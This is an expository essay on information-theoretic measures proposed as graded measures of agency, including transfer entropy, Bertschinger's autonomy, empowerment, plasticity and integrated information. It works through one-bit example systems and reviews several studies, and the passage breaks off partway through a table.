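# Transfer entropy and related information measures as graded measures of agency

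## What transfer entropy is and what a degree of agency would be

Transfer entropy is a quantity from information theory, the mathematical study of uncertainty and communication. It measures how much the past of one process, the source, reduces uncertainty about the next state of another process, the target, when the target's own past is already known. The physicist Thomas Schreiber proposed it in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000) as a way to tell which of two interacting systems drives the other. James, Barnett and Crutchfield reported in *Information Flows?* (2015) that Schreiber's paper was cited about a hundred times a year. Neuroscientists often use transfer entropy, for example to work out which brain regions carry information about the later activity of other regions.

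Some researchers also want to use transfer entropy, or something close to it, to measure how much of an agent a system is. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) describes agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. A hunting cat clearly has this capacity, a rock rolling downhill presumably does not, and philosophers have argued for decades about whether a thermostat does. Researchers hope that the exchange of information between a system, its own past and its surroundings could show how much agency the system has, without anyone first having to decide whether a thermostat is an agent. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on exactly what the quantity measures, which takes a few definitions to explain.

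### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable X is the average uncertainty about its value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of the value x, and the sum runs over all possible values of X. With the logarithm to base 2, the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits. Entropy in bits is also the average number of binary digits per draw that the best possible code needs to store a long series of independent draws. Some papers, such as *Unifying concepts in information-theoretic time-series analysis* (Bryant, Cliff and colleagues, 2026), use the natural logarithm instead and measure entropy in nats. One bit is about 0.69 nats.

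The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, after one has learned X. If Y is a copy of X, nothing remains. If the two have nothing to do with each other, learning X does not help and H(Y|X) equals H(Y). The difference between the uncertainty before and after is the mutual information:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Mutual information is zero when X and Y are independent and positive otherwise. It is also symmetric, so knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y by as much as knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. That makes it a poor guide to which variable influences the other. The readings of two thermometers in the same room have high mutual information, though neither thermometer affects the other.

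Conditional mutual information is the same quantity for an observer who already knows a third variable, Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z)

For the two thermometers, let Z be the temperature of the room. Someone who knows Z learns almost nothing about one thermometer by reading the other, so the conditional mutual information is close to zero. James and colleagues warn that conditioning on Z does not always remove what Z contributed, because it takes Z into account rather than subtracting it. The result can even be larger than the original mutual information. For example, two fair coins tossed separately share no information, but they share 1 bit for an observer who knows whether they landed alike, because that observer can work out one coin from the other.

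### From shared information to transfer entropy

Adding a time lag gives mutual information a direction, because it then measures how much the present state of X reduces uncertainty about the next state of Y. Schreiber considered this an improvement, though a somewhat arbitrary one, and pointed out that it fails when each system's state can be used to predict the other's because they share a history or receive the same input. For example, if two unconnected clocks both alternate between tick and tock, the present state of either one is enough to predict the next state of the other, so the lagged mutual information is 1 bit in both directions.

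Schreiber's alternative starts from what would hold if there were no influence at all. In that case the source's past would make no difference to the probabilities of the target's next state, for anyone who already had the target's past. Transfer entropy measures how far the actual probabilities depart from this. For an environment E as the source and a system S as the target, the definition reads:

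T(E→S) = Σ p(s′, s⁽ᵏ⁾, e⁽ˡ⁾) log₂ [ p(s′ | s⁽ᵏ⁾, e⁽ˡ⁾) / p(s′ | s⁽ᵏ⁾) ]

The symbol s′ stands for the system's next state, s⁽ᵏ⁾ for its last k states up to the present one, and e⁽ˡ⁾ for the last l states of the environment. The numbers k and l are the history lengths. The fraction inside the brackets compares two forecasts of s′, one made with the environment's past and one without it. When the two forecasts agree, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so that case adds nothing to the sum.

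The same quantity is a conditional mutual information, and one can write it as a difference of two uncertainties:

T(E→S) = I(S′; E⁽ˡ⁾ | S⁽ᵏ⁾) = H(S′ | S⁽ᵏ⁾) − H(S′ | S⁽ᵏ⁾, E⁽ˡ⁾)

This last form is the easiest to work with. It is the uncertainty about the system's next state given its own past, minus the uncertainty that remains given the environment's past as well. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018) uses the version with one step of history for both system and environment, and interprets it as the "new information" a system acquires about its surroundings at that step.

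Schreiber thought the most natural choices for the source's history length were l = k and l = 1, and he usually preferred l = 1 because it needs less computation. The choice of k, the length of the system's own history, matters more for interpretation. If k is too small, transfer entropy can count information as coming from the environment when the system's own older past already contained it.

The transfer entropy between the two clocks is correctly zero in both directions, because each clock's own past already fixes its next state and the other clock adds no information. Schreiber found the same result in a simulated chain of chaotic units, each receiving input only from its neighbour on one side. At one coupling strength, the chain settled into a regular alternation. The lagged mutual information between neighbours was then 1 bit and the transfer entropy was zero, although no information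 was being produced or exchanged. At all coupling strengths, the transfer entropy against the direction of coupling was consistent with zero.

Schreiber also tested the measure on the heart rate and breathing rate of a sleeping patient with sleep apnea, where the result was less clear. Lagged mutual information was nearly the same in both directions, while transfer entropy was larger from heart to breath over a considerable range of measurement scales. He added that both signals could be responding to a common external trigger. An analyst who knows the trigger can condition on it too, but it is often unknown.

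That caveat applies generally. Bryant and colleagues state that transfer entropy measures a contribution to predictability, not a causal effect, and *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) also warns against treating the two as interchangeable. The field's terminology blurs this distinction. *Quantifying the Evolutionary Self Structuring of Embodied Cognitive Networks* (2012), for example, treats "information flow" as another name for transfer entropy. James and colleagues accept transfer entropy as a measure of reduced uncertainty but reject the claim that it shows information moving from one place to another. Reading it only as a measure of reduced uncertainty is safe and is enough for the calculations here.

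### The loop between a system and its environment

To apply any of this to agency, one needs a picture of what the source and target are. The usual picture is a loop:

environment E → sensor → internal state S → action A → environment E′ → sensor → …

A heating thermostat's sensor measures the room's temperature, and its reading sets a switch that turns the heater on or off. The room then warms or cools, which changes the sensor's next reading. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) represents this loop as (S, A) → S′, where S is the agent's internal state, A is the intervention it selects, and S′ is the state after the environment responds. The separate symbol for action distinguishes a system that intervenes from one that only responds.

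Transfer entropy from E to S covers the incoming half of the loop. For the outgoing half, one can compute T(S→E) or a related quantity that involves the action itself. *From Prediction to Self* (2026), a study of minimal neural systems, uses the information that an action gives about the system's next observation when the system's history is already known. Its score, "agency gain", approximates a conditional mutual information under Gaussian assumptions.

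The boundary between the agent and its surroundings in the loop has to be chosen. Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. The stick may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. Many important quantities change with the boundary, and transfer entropy must be one of them, since moving the boundary changes which variables count as S and which as E. A reported value therefore always applies to a system with a particular choice of boundary.

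### What a degree of agency would add

Under the best-known definitions of agency, a system either is an agent or is not. Abel and colleagues use the definition that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde published in 2009, and state it as four conditions. The system must have a boundary that makes it an individual, be the source of its own actions, have goals or norms that regulate its interactions with the environment, and steer what happens to it according to those goals or norms. A system that fails any of these conditions has no agency. Abel and colleagues note that this makes agency binary, but they see room for a non-binary account.

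It is hard to decide where a binary definition of agency should draw the line. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023) requires, roughly, that a system model its surroundings and use the model in later interactions, and it accepts that two electrons can count as an agent. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, exclude even the thermostat, arguing that it merely reacts. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) write in *A Matter of Time* that there is still no consensus on the threshold at which a goal-directed system becomes an agent.

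A graded measure would make the threshold for agency less important. The thermostat could have a little agency and the cat a lot, so the debate would be about how much agency a system has rather than whether it has any. Researchers could also track how the value changes as a single system grows, learns or is damaged. Because the value is calculated from recorded states, two researchers who agree on the boundary, the variables and the estimation method should get the same result, even if their intuitions about agency differ.

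None of this shows that the figure measures agency. A precise measurement can still be of the wrong quantity, and this seems to be the main problem for every proposal of this kind. It is also unclear whether agency fits on a single scale. López-Díaz and Gershenson reject all-or-none attribution but replace it with a profile of several signatures, and the order they derive among types of organisation is only partial, so some pairs have no ranking.

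Kagan and colleagues instead sort systems into three ordered classes: those that react without memory, those that have memory but follow fixed rules, and those whose rules change with their own activity. Even with only three classes, the boundary between the first two is unclear. Their examples of the first class include the classical on/off thermostat, and their examples of the second include the "bang-bang" thermostat, which also switches between on and off. Perhaps the difference is that the second remembers its last position, but they do not say so. They claim that belonging to the third class is necessary for agency, but not that it is sufficient.

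A descriptive measure shows how a system's states and behaviour depend on one another and on the environment, whereas a normative account gives the standard by which that behaviour counts as success or failure, or as right or wrong.

### Three one-bit systems

Transfer entropy is easiest to understand in systems small enough to work out by hand. Let the environment E be a fair coin, tossed independently at each step, with outcomes 0 and 1. Let the system S hold one bit that starts as 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the coin. Three rules for the system's next state S′ give three systems.

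- The reflex copies the coin: S′ = E.
- The clock ignores the coin and alternates: S′ = not S.
- The gate combines the two: S′ = S XOR E. The operation XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they are the same. In practice this means that the gate keeps its state when the coin shows 0 and switches when the coin shows 1.

The current toss is always independent of the system's current state, because that state depends at most on earlier tosses. So the four combinations of S and E each have probability 1/4, and the rules determine what happens next.

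| S | E | S′ of the reflex | S′ of the clock | S′ of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With both history lengths set to one step (k = l = 1), transfer entropy is H(S′|S) − H(S′|S,E). The second term is zero for all three systems because S and E together determine S′, as the table shows. Transfer entropy therefore equals H(S′|S), the uncertainty about the next state given only the present state.

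For the reflex, suppose that S is 0. The first two rows of the table apply, and S′ is 0 in one and 1 in the other, so an observer who knows only S gives each value a probability of 1/2. The same is true if S is 1. H(S′|S) and T(E→S) are therefore both 1 bit.

For the clock, S′ is 1 in both rows where S is 0, and 0 in both rows where S is 1. An observer who knows S can already predict S′ with certainty, so learning the coin's value removes no uncertainty, and T(E→S) = 0 bits.

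For the gate, the toss determines whether S′ is 0 or 1, with the outcomes reversed when S is 1 instead of 0. For either value of S, the observer finds 0 and 1 equally likely, so T(E→S) = 1 bit.

Schreiber's sum gives the same values. For the reflex and the gate, the forecast with the coin assigns probability 1 to what happens and the forecast without it assigns 1/2, so each of the four rows contributes 1/4 × log₂ 2, or a quarter of a bit. For the clock, both forecasts assign probability 1, so each row contributes zero. T(S→E) is zero for all three systems because S does not affect the next toss.

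The clock scores zero, as it should, because it changes state at every step but none of those changes has anything to do with its surroundings. The gate's score also counts in favour of transfer entropy. Whether the coin toss is 0 or 1, the gate's next state, S′, is equally likely to be either, so the lagged mutual information is zero. But the coin does affect what the gate does, and transfer entropy detects this. The same happened in Schreiber's simplest simulation, a chain of units reduced to zeros and ones. The lagged mutual information was exactly zero, while the transfer entropy was positive and, for weak coupling, grew with the square of the coupling strength.

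James and colleagues analyse the same gate. They also obtain 1 bit when they condition on the whole past of both series instead of a single step, so the result is not due to using too short a history.

One bit is also the maximum score for any of these systems, because transfer entropy cannot exceed the uncertainty about the next state, and a system that holds one bit has at most 1 bit of uncertainty. A larger device that only copied the results of eight fair coin flips at every step would score 8 bits. A high value by itself may therefore reflect only a high-capacity channel.

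The reflex and the gate both hold one bit and receive one coin, so width cannot explain why they tie. When the coin shows 1, the reflex always goes to 1, whereas the gate switches state, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. An observer can therefore predict the reflex from the coin alone, but needs both the coin and the present state to predict the gate. *Modes of Information Flow* (2018) uses the reflex's rule as its model of one kind of dependence and faults transfer entropy for failing to separate it from the kind that appears only when one also observes the target's past. *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* (2019), which tabulates the values for all two-input binary gates, objects that with XOR, transfer entropy credits all the information to one input and none to the other. If behaviour that varies with a system's own state has anything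 to do with agency, the gate ought to rank above the reflex, but transfer entropy gives each of them exactly 1 bit.

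## The view that agency is the balance of influence between a system and its environment

One group of proposals holds that a system is an agent to the extent that its own state, rather than its surroundings, determines what it does next. On this view, a swallow is more of an agent than a leaf blown about in the same wind. Someone who knows the wind can predict much of the leaf's path, but they would have to know something about the swallow to predict where it will fly. *Hybrid Life* (2022) sums up one version of the view as "the more self-predictability, the more agency".

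The view fits the common requirement that an agent be the source of its own actions, and a researcher can apply it to a bacterium or a robot without first knowing its goals. It also distinguishes between systems that look equally capable. In *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022) point out that two artificial agents can earn the same reward while one reacts to whatever is in front of it and the other relies on its internal state. The two should then respond differently when something disturbs their inputs. Albantakis (2021) notes in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* that, in biology, people usually associate more intelligent behaviour with greater autonomy from the environment. Simple organisms seem to act by reflex, while more intelligent ones depend increasingly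 on memory and learned preferences.

### Conditional autonomy and self-prediction

The best-developed proposal comes from Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*. They call it tentative, and they call what they measure autonomy rather than agency. Their starting point is conditional autonomy:

A0 = I(S′;S|E) = H(S′|E) − H(S′|S,E)

The first term, H(S′|E), is the uncertainty about the system's next state given the present state of the environment. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) calls this "non-heteronomy", meaning that the environment does not determine what the system does. But a system could satisfy this by behaving at random. If it tossed a private coin at every step to set its next state, that state would depend on neither the environment nor the system's own present state. The second term subtracts this randomness, so such a system scores zero.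 The remainder measures the part of the next state that the system itself helps to determine.

The full measure, Aₘ, also conditions on m earlier states of the environment. Otherwise, it could attribute to the system an effect that the environment caused several steps earlier.

Bertschinger and colleagues recommend conditional autonomy when the environment drives the system and the system cannot influence the environment. Any correlation between the two must then come from the environment, so it makes sense to credit the environment with everything its states can predict and the system with only the remainder.

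When the system has full control over its environment, this reasoning fails. Consider someone walking across wet sand. Their footprints are a good guide to where the next step will land, and an observer who already knows the footprints learns little more from the walker's present state. Conditional autonomy would be low, although the walker made the footprints. For such cases Bertschinger and colleagues recommend ignoring the environment and using self-prediction:

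A* = I(S′;S) = H(S′) − H(S′|S)

Most agents influence their environment and are influenced by it, so neither recommendation quite applies. If one of the two clocks that alternate in step is the system and the other is its environment, either clock's present state fixes the system's next state, so self-prediction is 1 bit and conditional autonomy is zero. The records would be the same whether the system copied the environment's rhythm, the environment copied the system's, or the two had no connection. Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and define a "causal" version of autonomy for cases where one knows which part acts on which.

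### Informational closure

A system is informationally closed when the transfer entropy from its environment is zero, meaning that an observer who knows the system's state cannot predict its next state any better by also observing the environment. Closure is trivial for the clock in an environment of coin tosses, because the clock is independent of the coins. The clock in the alternating environment is also closed, but its next state carries information about the environment that its present state already contained.

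Non-trivial informational closure is meant to pick out this second kind of case:

I(S′;E) − I(S′;E|S) = A* − A0

The first term is the total information that the environment's state provides about the system's next state. The second, the transfer entropy T(E→S), is the information it provides when the system's own state is already known. A positive difference means that the system already held some of the relevant information. Biehl and Kanai (2020), in *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter*, find this difference appealing because it may capture an abstract notion of modelling that does not depend on how the system is built or on finding an explicit representation inside it.

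The equality with A* − A0 follows from adding up the same information in two orders. Together, S and E give some total amount of information about S′. One can count what S gives and then what E adds, or what E gives and then what S adds:

A* + T(E→S) = I(S′;E) + A0

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, set out this relation, and rearranging it gives the formula for non-trivial closure.

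All these quantities are easy to compute for the three one-bit systems, where the environment is a fair coin:

- For the reflex, which copies the coin, E fixes S′ completely. H(S′|E) is zero and so is A0. The system's own state says nothing about what comes next, so A* is zero too. Non-trivial closure is 1 − 1 = 0.
- For the clock, which alternates, E says nothing about S′ and S says everything. A0 and A* are both 1 bit, and non-trivial closure is 0 − 0 = 0.
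- For the gate, which switches state when the coin shows 1, neither S nor E is any use alone. An observer who knows E is still 1 bit short and gains that bit by learning S, so A0 is 1. Without E, learning S gains nothing, so A* is 0. Non-trivial closure is 0 − 1 = −1.

| System | T(E→S) | A0 | A* | Non-trivial closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clock | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gate | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
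| Clock in an environment that alternates in step | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Conditional autonomy separates the gate from the reflex, which transfer entropy could not do. But Bertschinger and colleagues' recommendation of conditional autonomy does not cover the gate, because it assumes that system and environment do not act synergistically, and in the gate they act only synergistically. Bertschinger and colleagues say that when only the combination determines the outcome, one cannot attribute causation to the system or to the environment alone. In the abstract of an earlier working paper, Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues gave one-way influence as the only condition, so the exception for synergy seems to have been a later discovery.

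The clock poses a different problem. It has the highest possible score on both measures of autonomy, and would have the same score if its environment vanished. A system that never changes can score just as high. An example is a large batch of memory cells, each set to 0 or 1 at random and keeping its value forever. Across the batch, a cell's present state predicts its next state perfectly and the environment predicts nothing, so A0 and A* are again 1 bit. Bertschinger (2009), in *Autonomy*, a summary of the research, reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory. These examples suggest that the relationship may be too close, at least for anyone who wants to read autonomy as agency.

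Non-trivial closure is zero for the coin-ignoring clock, but it is at its maximum for a clock that happens to run in step with its surroundings, whether or not the two are connected. A high value also does not mean that little information comes in from outside, as Albantakis warns. For example, a two-bit system made up of the in-step clock and a reflex that copies a coin has 1 bit of non-trivial closure, but also receives 1 bit of transfer entropy from its environment.

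Bertschinger and colleagues also tried their measure on an agent moving through space, on "gliders" (patterns that travel across the grid of the Game of Life, a simple computational world), and on a model of a self-maintaining cell. They concluded that they had taken the division between system and environment for granted, and that it was more problematic than it had seemed.

### A version for continuous signals

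Researchers usually record positions, speeds or voltages rather than bits, and it takes a lot of data to estimate conditional mutual information from those. In 2010 the neuroscientist Anil Seth proposed a more practical measure based on Granger causality, a method from economics. One series "Granger-causes" another if its past improves a linear prediction of the other beyond what the other's own past allows. Seth turned the question around and asked how much a system's own past improves a prediction made from the past of its environment:

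G-autonomy = ln (error variance without the system's own past / error variance with it)

If adding the system's own past halves the variance of the prediction error, G-autonomy is ln 2, or about 0.69. If it makes no difference, the ratio is 1 and G-autonomy is zero. For variables with a joint Gaussian distribution, the log ratio is exactly twice the corresponding conditional mutual information in nats, so Seth's measure is closely related to Aₘ.

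Ordinary linear regression, however, misses some kinds of dependence. Suppose each one-bit system occasionally breaks its rule, so that no prediction is perfect. The reflex still scores zero and the clock scores high, as on conditional autonomy. But the gate now scores zero too, because its next state has no linear relation to its present state or to the coin. Neither regression predicts anything, so the two error variances are equal.

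### Empowerment and plasticity

So far the measures ask what determines the system's next state. None of them asks whether the system can do anything to its surroundings, which is odd if agency has to do with steering outcomes. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced a measure of this in 2005 and called it empowerment:

empowerment = max I(A₁,…,Aₙ ; Oₙ)

Here A₁ to Aₙ are n successive actions and Oₙ is the observation that follows them. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions of the action sequence, so empowerment is a channel capacity, the most information the agent could send through the world to its own sensors. A thermostat has 1 bit of empowerment over one step if switching its heater on always produces a warm reading and switching it off always produces a cold one. It has none if the heater is broken. The reflex, the clock and the gate also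 have none, because nothing they do affects the next toss.

Because empowerment is a maximum over the ways an agent could choose its actions, it measures what the agent could do rather than what it does. A cat and a thermostat that could operate the same switch in the same way would have the same empowerment with respect to that switch. The measure therefore reflects the agent's body and situation more than whatever is choosing the actions.

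Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, add the opposite direction. They define plasticity as the extent to which an agent's observations influence its actions. To measure it they use directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990:

I(O→A) = Σ I(O₁,…,Oᵢ ; Aᵢ | A₁,…,Aᵢ₋₁)

The sum runs over every time step i of the interaction. Each term is in effect a transfer entropy from observations to actions, with a history that goes back to the start. Abel and colleagues generalise the formula so that the observations and actions can come from any two stretches of time. Plasticity is the largest value of this quantity over a chosen set of one or more environments. Their version of empowerment is the same quantity from actions to observations, maximised over a set of agents.

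The "mirror" in the title follows from how the paper defines agents and environments. An agent is a function from the history of the interaction to the next action, and an environment is a function from the history to the next observation. Swapping the labels turns one into the other. An agent's plasticity therefore equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. For example, if Alice and Bob play poker and each one's bets are the other's observations, Alice's plasticity is Bob's empowerment.

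An agent also cannot maximise plasticity and empowerment together. Over the same stretch of time, the directed information in the two directions adds up to the total information that actions and observations share, given what came before, and that total cannot exceed the capacity of the actions or of the observations. Abel and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and the light goes on or off at random. The lever's control over the light increases steadily from room to room and is complete in the rightmost one. The mouse therefore has the most plasticity in the leftmost room and the most empowerment in the rightmost.

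They then speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. They prove that a system whose actions depend only on its own past actions has zero plasticity in every environment, so the clock, which has the maximum autonomy score, would not be an agent under this criterion.

Their criterion has difficulty with determinism, though. They acknowledge that a fully deterministic environment forces every agent's plasticity to zero, because the environment could not have unfolded differently. By the mirror result, a deterministic agent has zero empowerment if one considers only what it actually does. For example, a thermostat that always turns the heater on below 19 degrees heats the room but would have zero empowerment, because anyone who knows the temperature already knows what the switch will do. Considering other things the thermostat could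 have done restores its empowerment, but then someone has to decide which alternatives count.

Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, study agents that pursue plasticity alone. In a small world with two states and two actions, the agent that their algorithm found had about 0.92 bits of plasticity, out of a possible 1, and 0 bits of empowerment. It always took one action in the first state and the other action in the second, so its actions carried no information beyond the state. They also built a grid of 35 squares with two rooms. In one room the agent could move freely, and in the other every action sent it to a random square. The plasticity-seeking agent headed for the random room, where it had the least control. This was preliminary work on toy problems, but it is fairly good evidence that being influenced by one's surroundings is not enough for agency.

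### An operational criterion from artificial life

Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia, in *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model* (2018), explicitly sought to quantify degrees of agency. They objected that correlations of the kind Bertschinger and colleagues use cannot be used to locate the boundary between an agent and its environment. They also thought that a moving boundary might be characteristic of agents, with parts of the surroundings falling inside it at some moments and outside it at others.

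They measured this with integrated information, written Φ, which is roughly how much a whole system constrains its own states beyond what its parts do separately. Their model has a sensor unit, a motor unit and an environment unit, each with two possible states, connected in a loop. An extra connection from motor to sensor lets the agent modulate its own input. At each moment they compared the Φ of the agent alone with the Φ of the agent and environment together. Calling the difference ΔΦ, they defined agency as:

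average of |ΔΦ| − |average of ΔΦ|

If either the agent alone or the combined system is always the more integrated unit, the two terms are equal and the score is zero. If ΔΦ alternates between 0.1 and −0.1, the score is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1. In the model, the score rose above zero only when the strength of the extra connection was near 1.1. The agent was practically blind to its environment when the connection was stronger and merged with it when the connection was weaker.

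Aguilera and colleagues then gave the agent the task of staying in the light. Its environment had two squares, one of them lit, and the light had a 1 in 32 chance of moving to the other square at each step. An evolutionary algorithm selected agents for the time they spent in the light, using a population of 100 over 5,000 generations. The researchers repeated this for 36 strengths of coupling between agent and environment and computed the agency score of the 20 best agents at each strength.

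Most of these agents scored zero at every coupling strength except about 1, where most scored above zero. Aguilera and colleagues speculate that the task was possible but not trivial at that strength, so an agent had to combine noisy inputs over time. With stronger coupling, the task became easier and an agent could just react. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. The result also means that most of the best performers had no agency by this measure, so success at the task usually did not require whatever the score captures.

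### Autonomy and control in paired movement

Bermperidis, Rai and Torres (2024) take the balance of influence more literally in *Digital screener of socio-motor agency balancing motor autonomy and motor control*. They recorded 29 children aged 4 to 15 and two clinicians during a standard diagnostic assessment for autism. The main analyses cover 26 of the children, 11 neurotypical and 15 autistic. Each child and clinician wore sensors on both wrists and the torso, which recorded movement 128 times a second. The researchers converted rotation speed into a series of ones (bursts of activity) and zeros (quiet moments) and analysed it in windows of about 7.8 seconds.

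From these recordings they computed three quantities:

- Motor autonomy is the entropy rate of a person's movement, or how unpredictable the next moment is given that person's own past.
- Motor control is the signal-to-noise ratio of the movement. Smooth, steady movement has a high ratio.
- Transfer entropy runs in each direction between child and clinician, with a history length of 20 samples.

They describe agency as the balance of autonomy and control. Transfer entropy shows who is leading whom.

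Transfer entropy from clinician to child was lower when the child's entropy rate was higher, and higher when the clinician's entropy rate was higher. The same pattern held in the other direction. Autonomy increased with age in both groups. Control fell with age among the autistic children (p = 0.046), while the slight rise among the neurotypical children was not statistically significant (p = 0.36). A classifier that used these measures and two others to separate the groups reached an area under the curve of 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bermperidis and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was modest, and with 26 children spread over such a wide range of ages, the trends need replication.

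A separate problem is whether the quantities measure what their names suggest. If one step of history is enough, the entropy rate is H(S′|S), the same term that Bertschinger and colleagues subtract when they calculate self-prediction. The entropy rate therefore gives the reflex 1 bit of autonomy and the clock none, while self-prediction reverses these values.

Bermperidis and colleagues justify their choice by arguing that people are hard to control when their movements cannot be predicted. They also say that complete randomness would be as bad for a social exchange as complete predictability, but their score does not penalize extreme randomness. They conclude that adding noise to the movement signal could raise a person's autonomy. They also sometimes define agency as autonomy divided by control. On that definition, a child whose movements became noisier would gain agency, because autonomy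 would rise and control would fall.

### Whether incoming information counts for or against agency

These proposals describe influence passing between a system and its environment, but they disagree about which direction of influence should be greater. A system between the clock and the reflex illustrates the disagreement. At each step it copies the coin with probability q and otherwise alternates, so it is the clock at q = 0 and the reflex at q = 1.

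| q | T(E→S) | A* | A0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

As q increases, transfer entropy from the coin steadily rises and self-prediction steadily falls, so anyone who equates agency with self-prediction has to say that the system is becoming less of an agent. If the system's state is also its action, then its plasticity per step is the transfer entropy in the table. For Abel and colleagues, an agent needs both plasticity and empowerment, so the system cannot be an agent when q is zero and meets the first requirement as soon as q is above zero. They would not favor the highest possible q, because plasticity uses up capacity that empowerment also needs.

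Bermperidis and colleagues treat incoming influence as a loss of autonomy. They interpret high transfer entropy from clinician to child as a sign that the clinician is leading, and they define autonomy as the child's ability to lead as much as the clinician does. Aguilera and colleagues attribute agency to a system only when the balance of influence shifts, not when it constantly favors either the system or its environment.

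Part of this disagreement may be about words. Independence from one's surroundings and sensitivity to them are different properties, and an animal that finds food and avoids predators presumably needs both. A researcher could report the two separately, but this gives up the single scale that made the idea of a balance attractive. Combining them into one scale requires a rule for weighting independence against sensitivity, and none of these proposals derives one.

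The gate poses a harder problem because the two quantities do not trade off. Its transfer entropy from the environment and its conditional autonomy are both at their maximum of 1 bit, although its next state contains only 1 bit in total. Both measures count the same bit, which exists only in the combination of the gate's state and the coin, so there is no correct way to divide it between the system and its environment.

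## The view that agency is the integration of information

The one bit that the gate and the coin produce only together makes it hard to divide influence between a system and its environment. Other researchers think a measure of agency should capture how much a system combines information. On their view, a hunting cat is more of an agent than a thermostat because it combines more information before it moves, including the rustle in the grass, the distance to the mouse and its own hunger. For them, it doesn't matter whether the cat influences the garden more than the garden influences the cat.

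This view avoids some odd results of the earlier measures. Copying more coins raises a device's transfer entropy, and adding memory cells that never change raises its conditional autonomy, even though the parts of each device don't interact. A measure of integration would stay at zero in both cases.

### Desmond and Huneman's bow tie

In *The integrated information theory of agency*, Desmond and Huneman (2022) proposed interpreting the measures of integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, as measures of agency. They were commenting on an article by Merker, Williford and Rudrauf that criticised the theory. If consciousness is just efficient network activity, then a great many systems have it, and Desmond and Huneman agreed that this waters down the concept.

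Desmond and Huneman also saw a mismatch between consciousness and the way the theory measures it. Experience is first-person, but researchers calculate integration from what they can observe from outside, and must still explain why integration should come with experience. Agency needs no such explanation, Desmond and Huneman argued, because outsiders can observe goal-directedness. An organism's goal is what it tries to achieve by various means, even when its surroundings change or get in the way, as when a cat finds the gap in a hedge blocked and goes over the wall instead.

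Desmond and Huneman draw agency as a bow tie. One wing stands for the many states the environment could be in, the other for the many things the organism could do, and the knot for a small number of goals. Without the idea of a goal, an observer would need a long list of what a cat does in each situation. Saying that the cat is after a mouse replaces most of that list. Desmond and Huneman identify agency with this pattern of connections between situations and behaviours.

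The view that everything is an agent parallels panpsychism, the view that everything is conscious to some degree. Desmond and Huneman think it is easier to deal with than panpsychism because they hold, in a Kantian spirit, that attributing agency is a way of explaining complex behaviour and not a claim about what the world contains. On their view, calling a rolling rock an agent is only a poor explanation of its behaviour.

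This is probably the best case for linking agency with integration, but Desmond and Huneman give no rule for combining the bow tie's three quantities (situations, behaviours and goals) into a degree of agency. The number of goals also depends on the description, since a cat could be described as having twenty goals or only the goal of staying alive. Desmond and Huneman rely on existing measures of integration to supply the degree, so it matters what those measures capture.

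### How integrated information works

Aguilera and colleagues took Φ from integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004. The current version, in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), starts from properties that the theory takes to be essential to all experience and works out what a physical system must be like to have them. Those properties do not include goals or behaviour.

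The calculation begins with how far the system's present state narrows down its own past and future. Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, explains this for a "mechanism", which is one element or a group of elements within the system. If the mechanism is in state m, its effect information is the distance D between two probability distributions over the system's next state z′:

ei = D( p(z′|m), p(z′) )

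The distribution p(z′|m) takes the mechanism's state into account, unlike p(z′). Cause information compares two distributions over the system's previous state in the same way. Investigators set the system to each possible state equally often instead of waiting for the states to occur, which helps them tell causes from correlations.

They then cut the system into parts and see how much of this information disappears. Φ is roughly the loss from the cut that does the least damage. Three systems with two bits each, A and B, show how this works:

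- Memory cells: A and B each keep their own value.
- Swap: A takes B's value and B takes A's.
- Chain: A copies a coin and B copies A.

Suppose that all four combinations of A and B are equally likely, and that cutting a connection replaces whatever it carried with a random bit.

| System | Bits the present state gives about the next | Bits lost if A cannot affect B | Bits lost if B cannot affect A | Smallest loss |
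|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory cells | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
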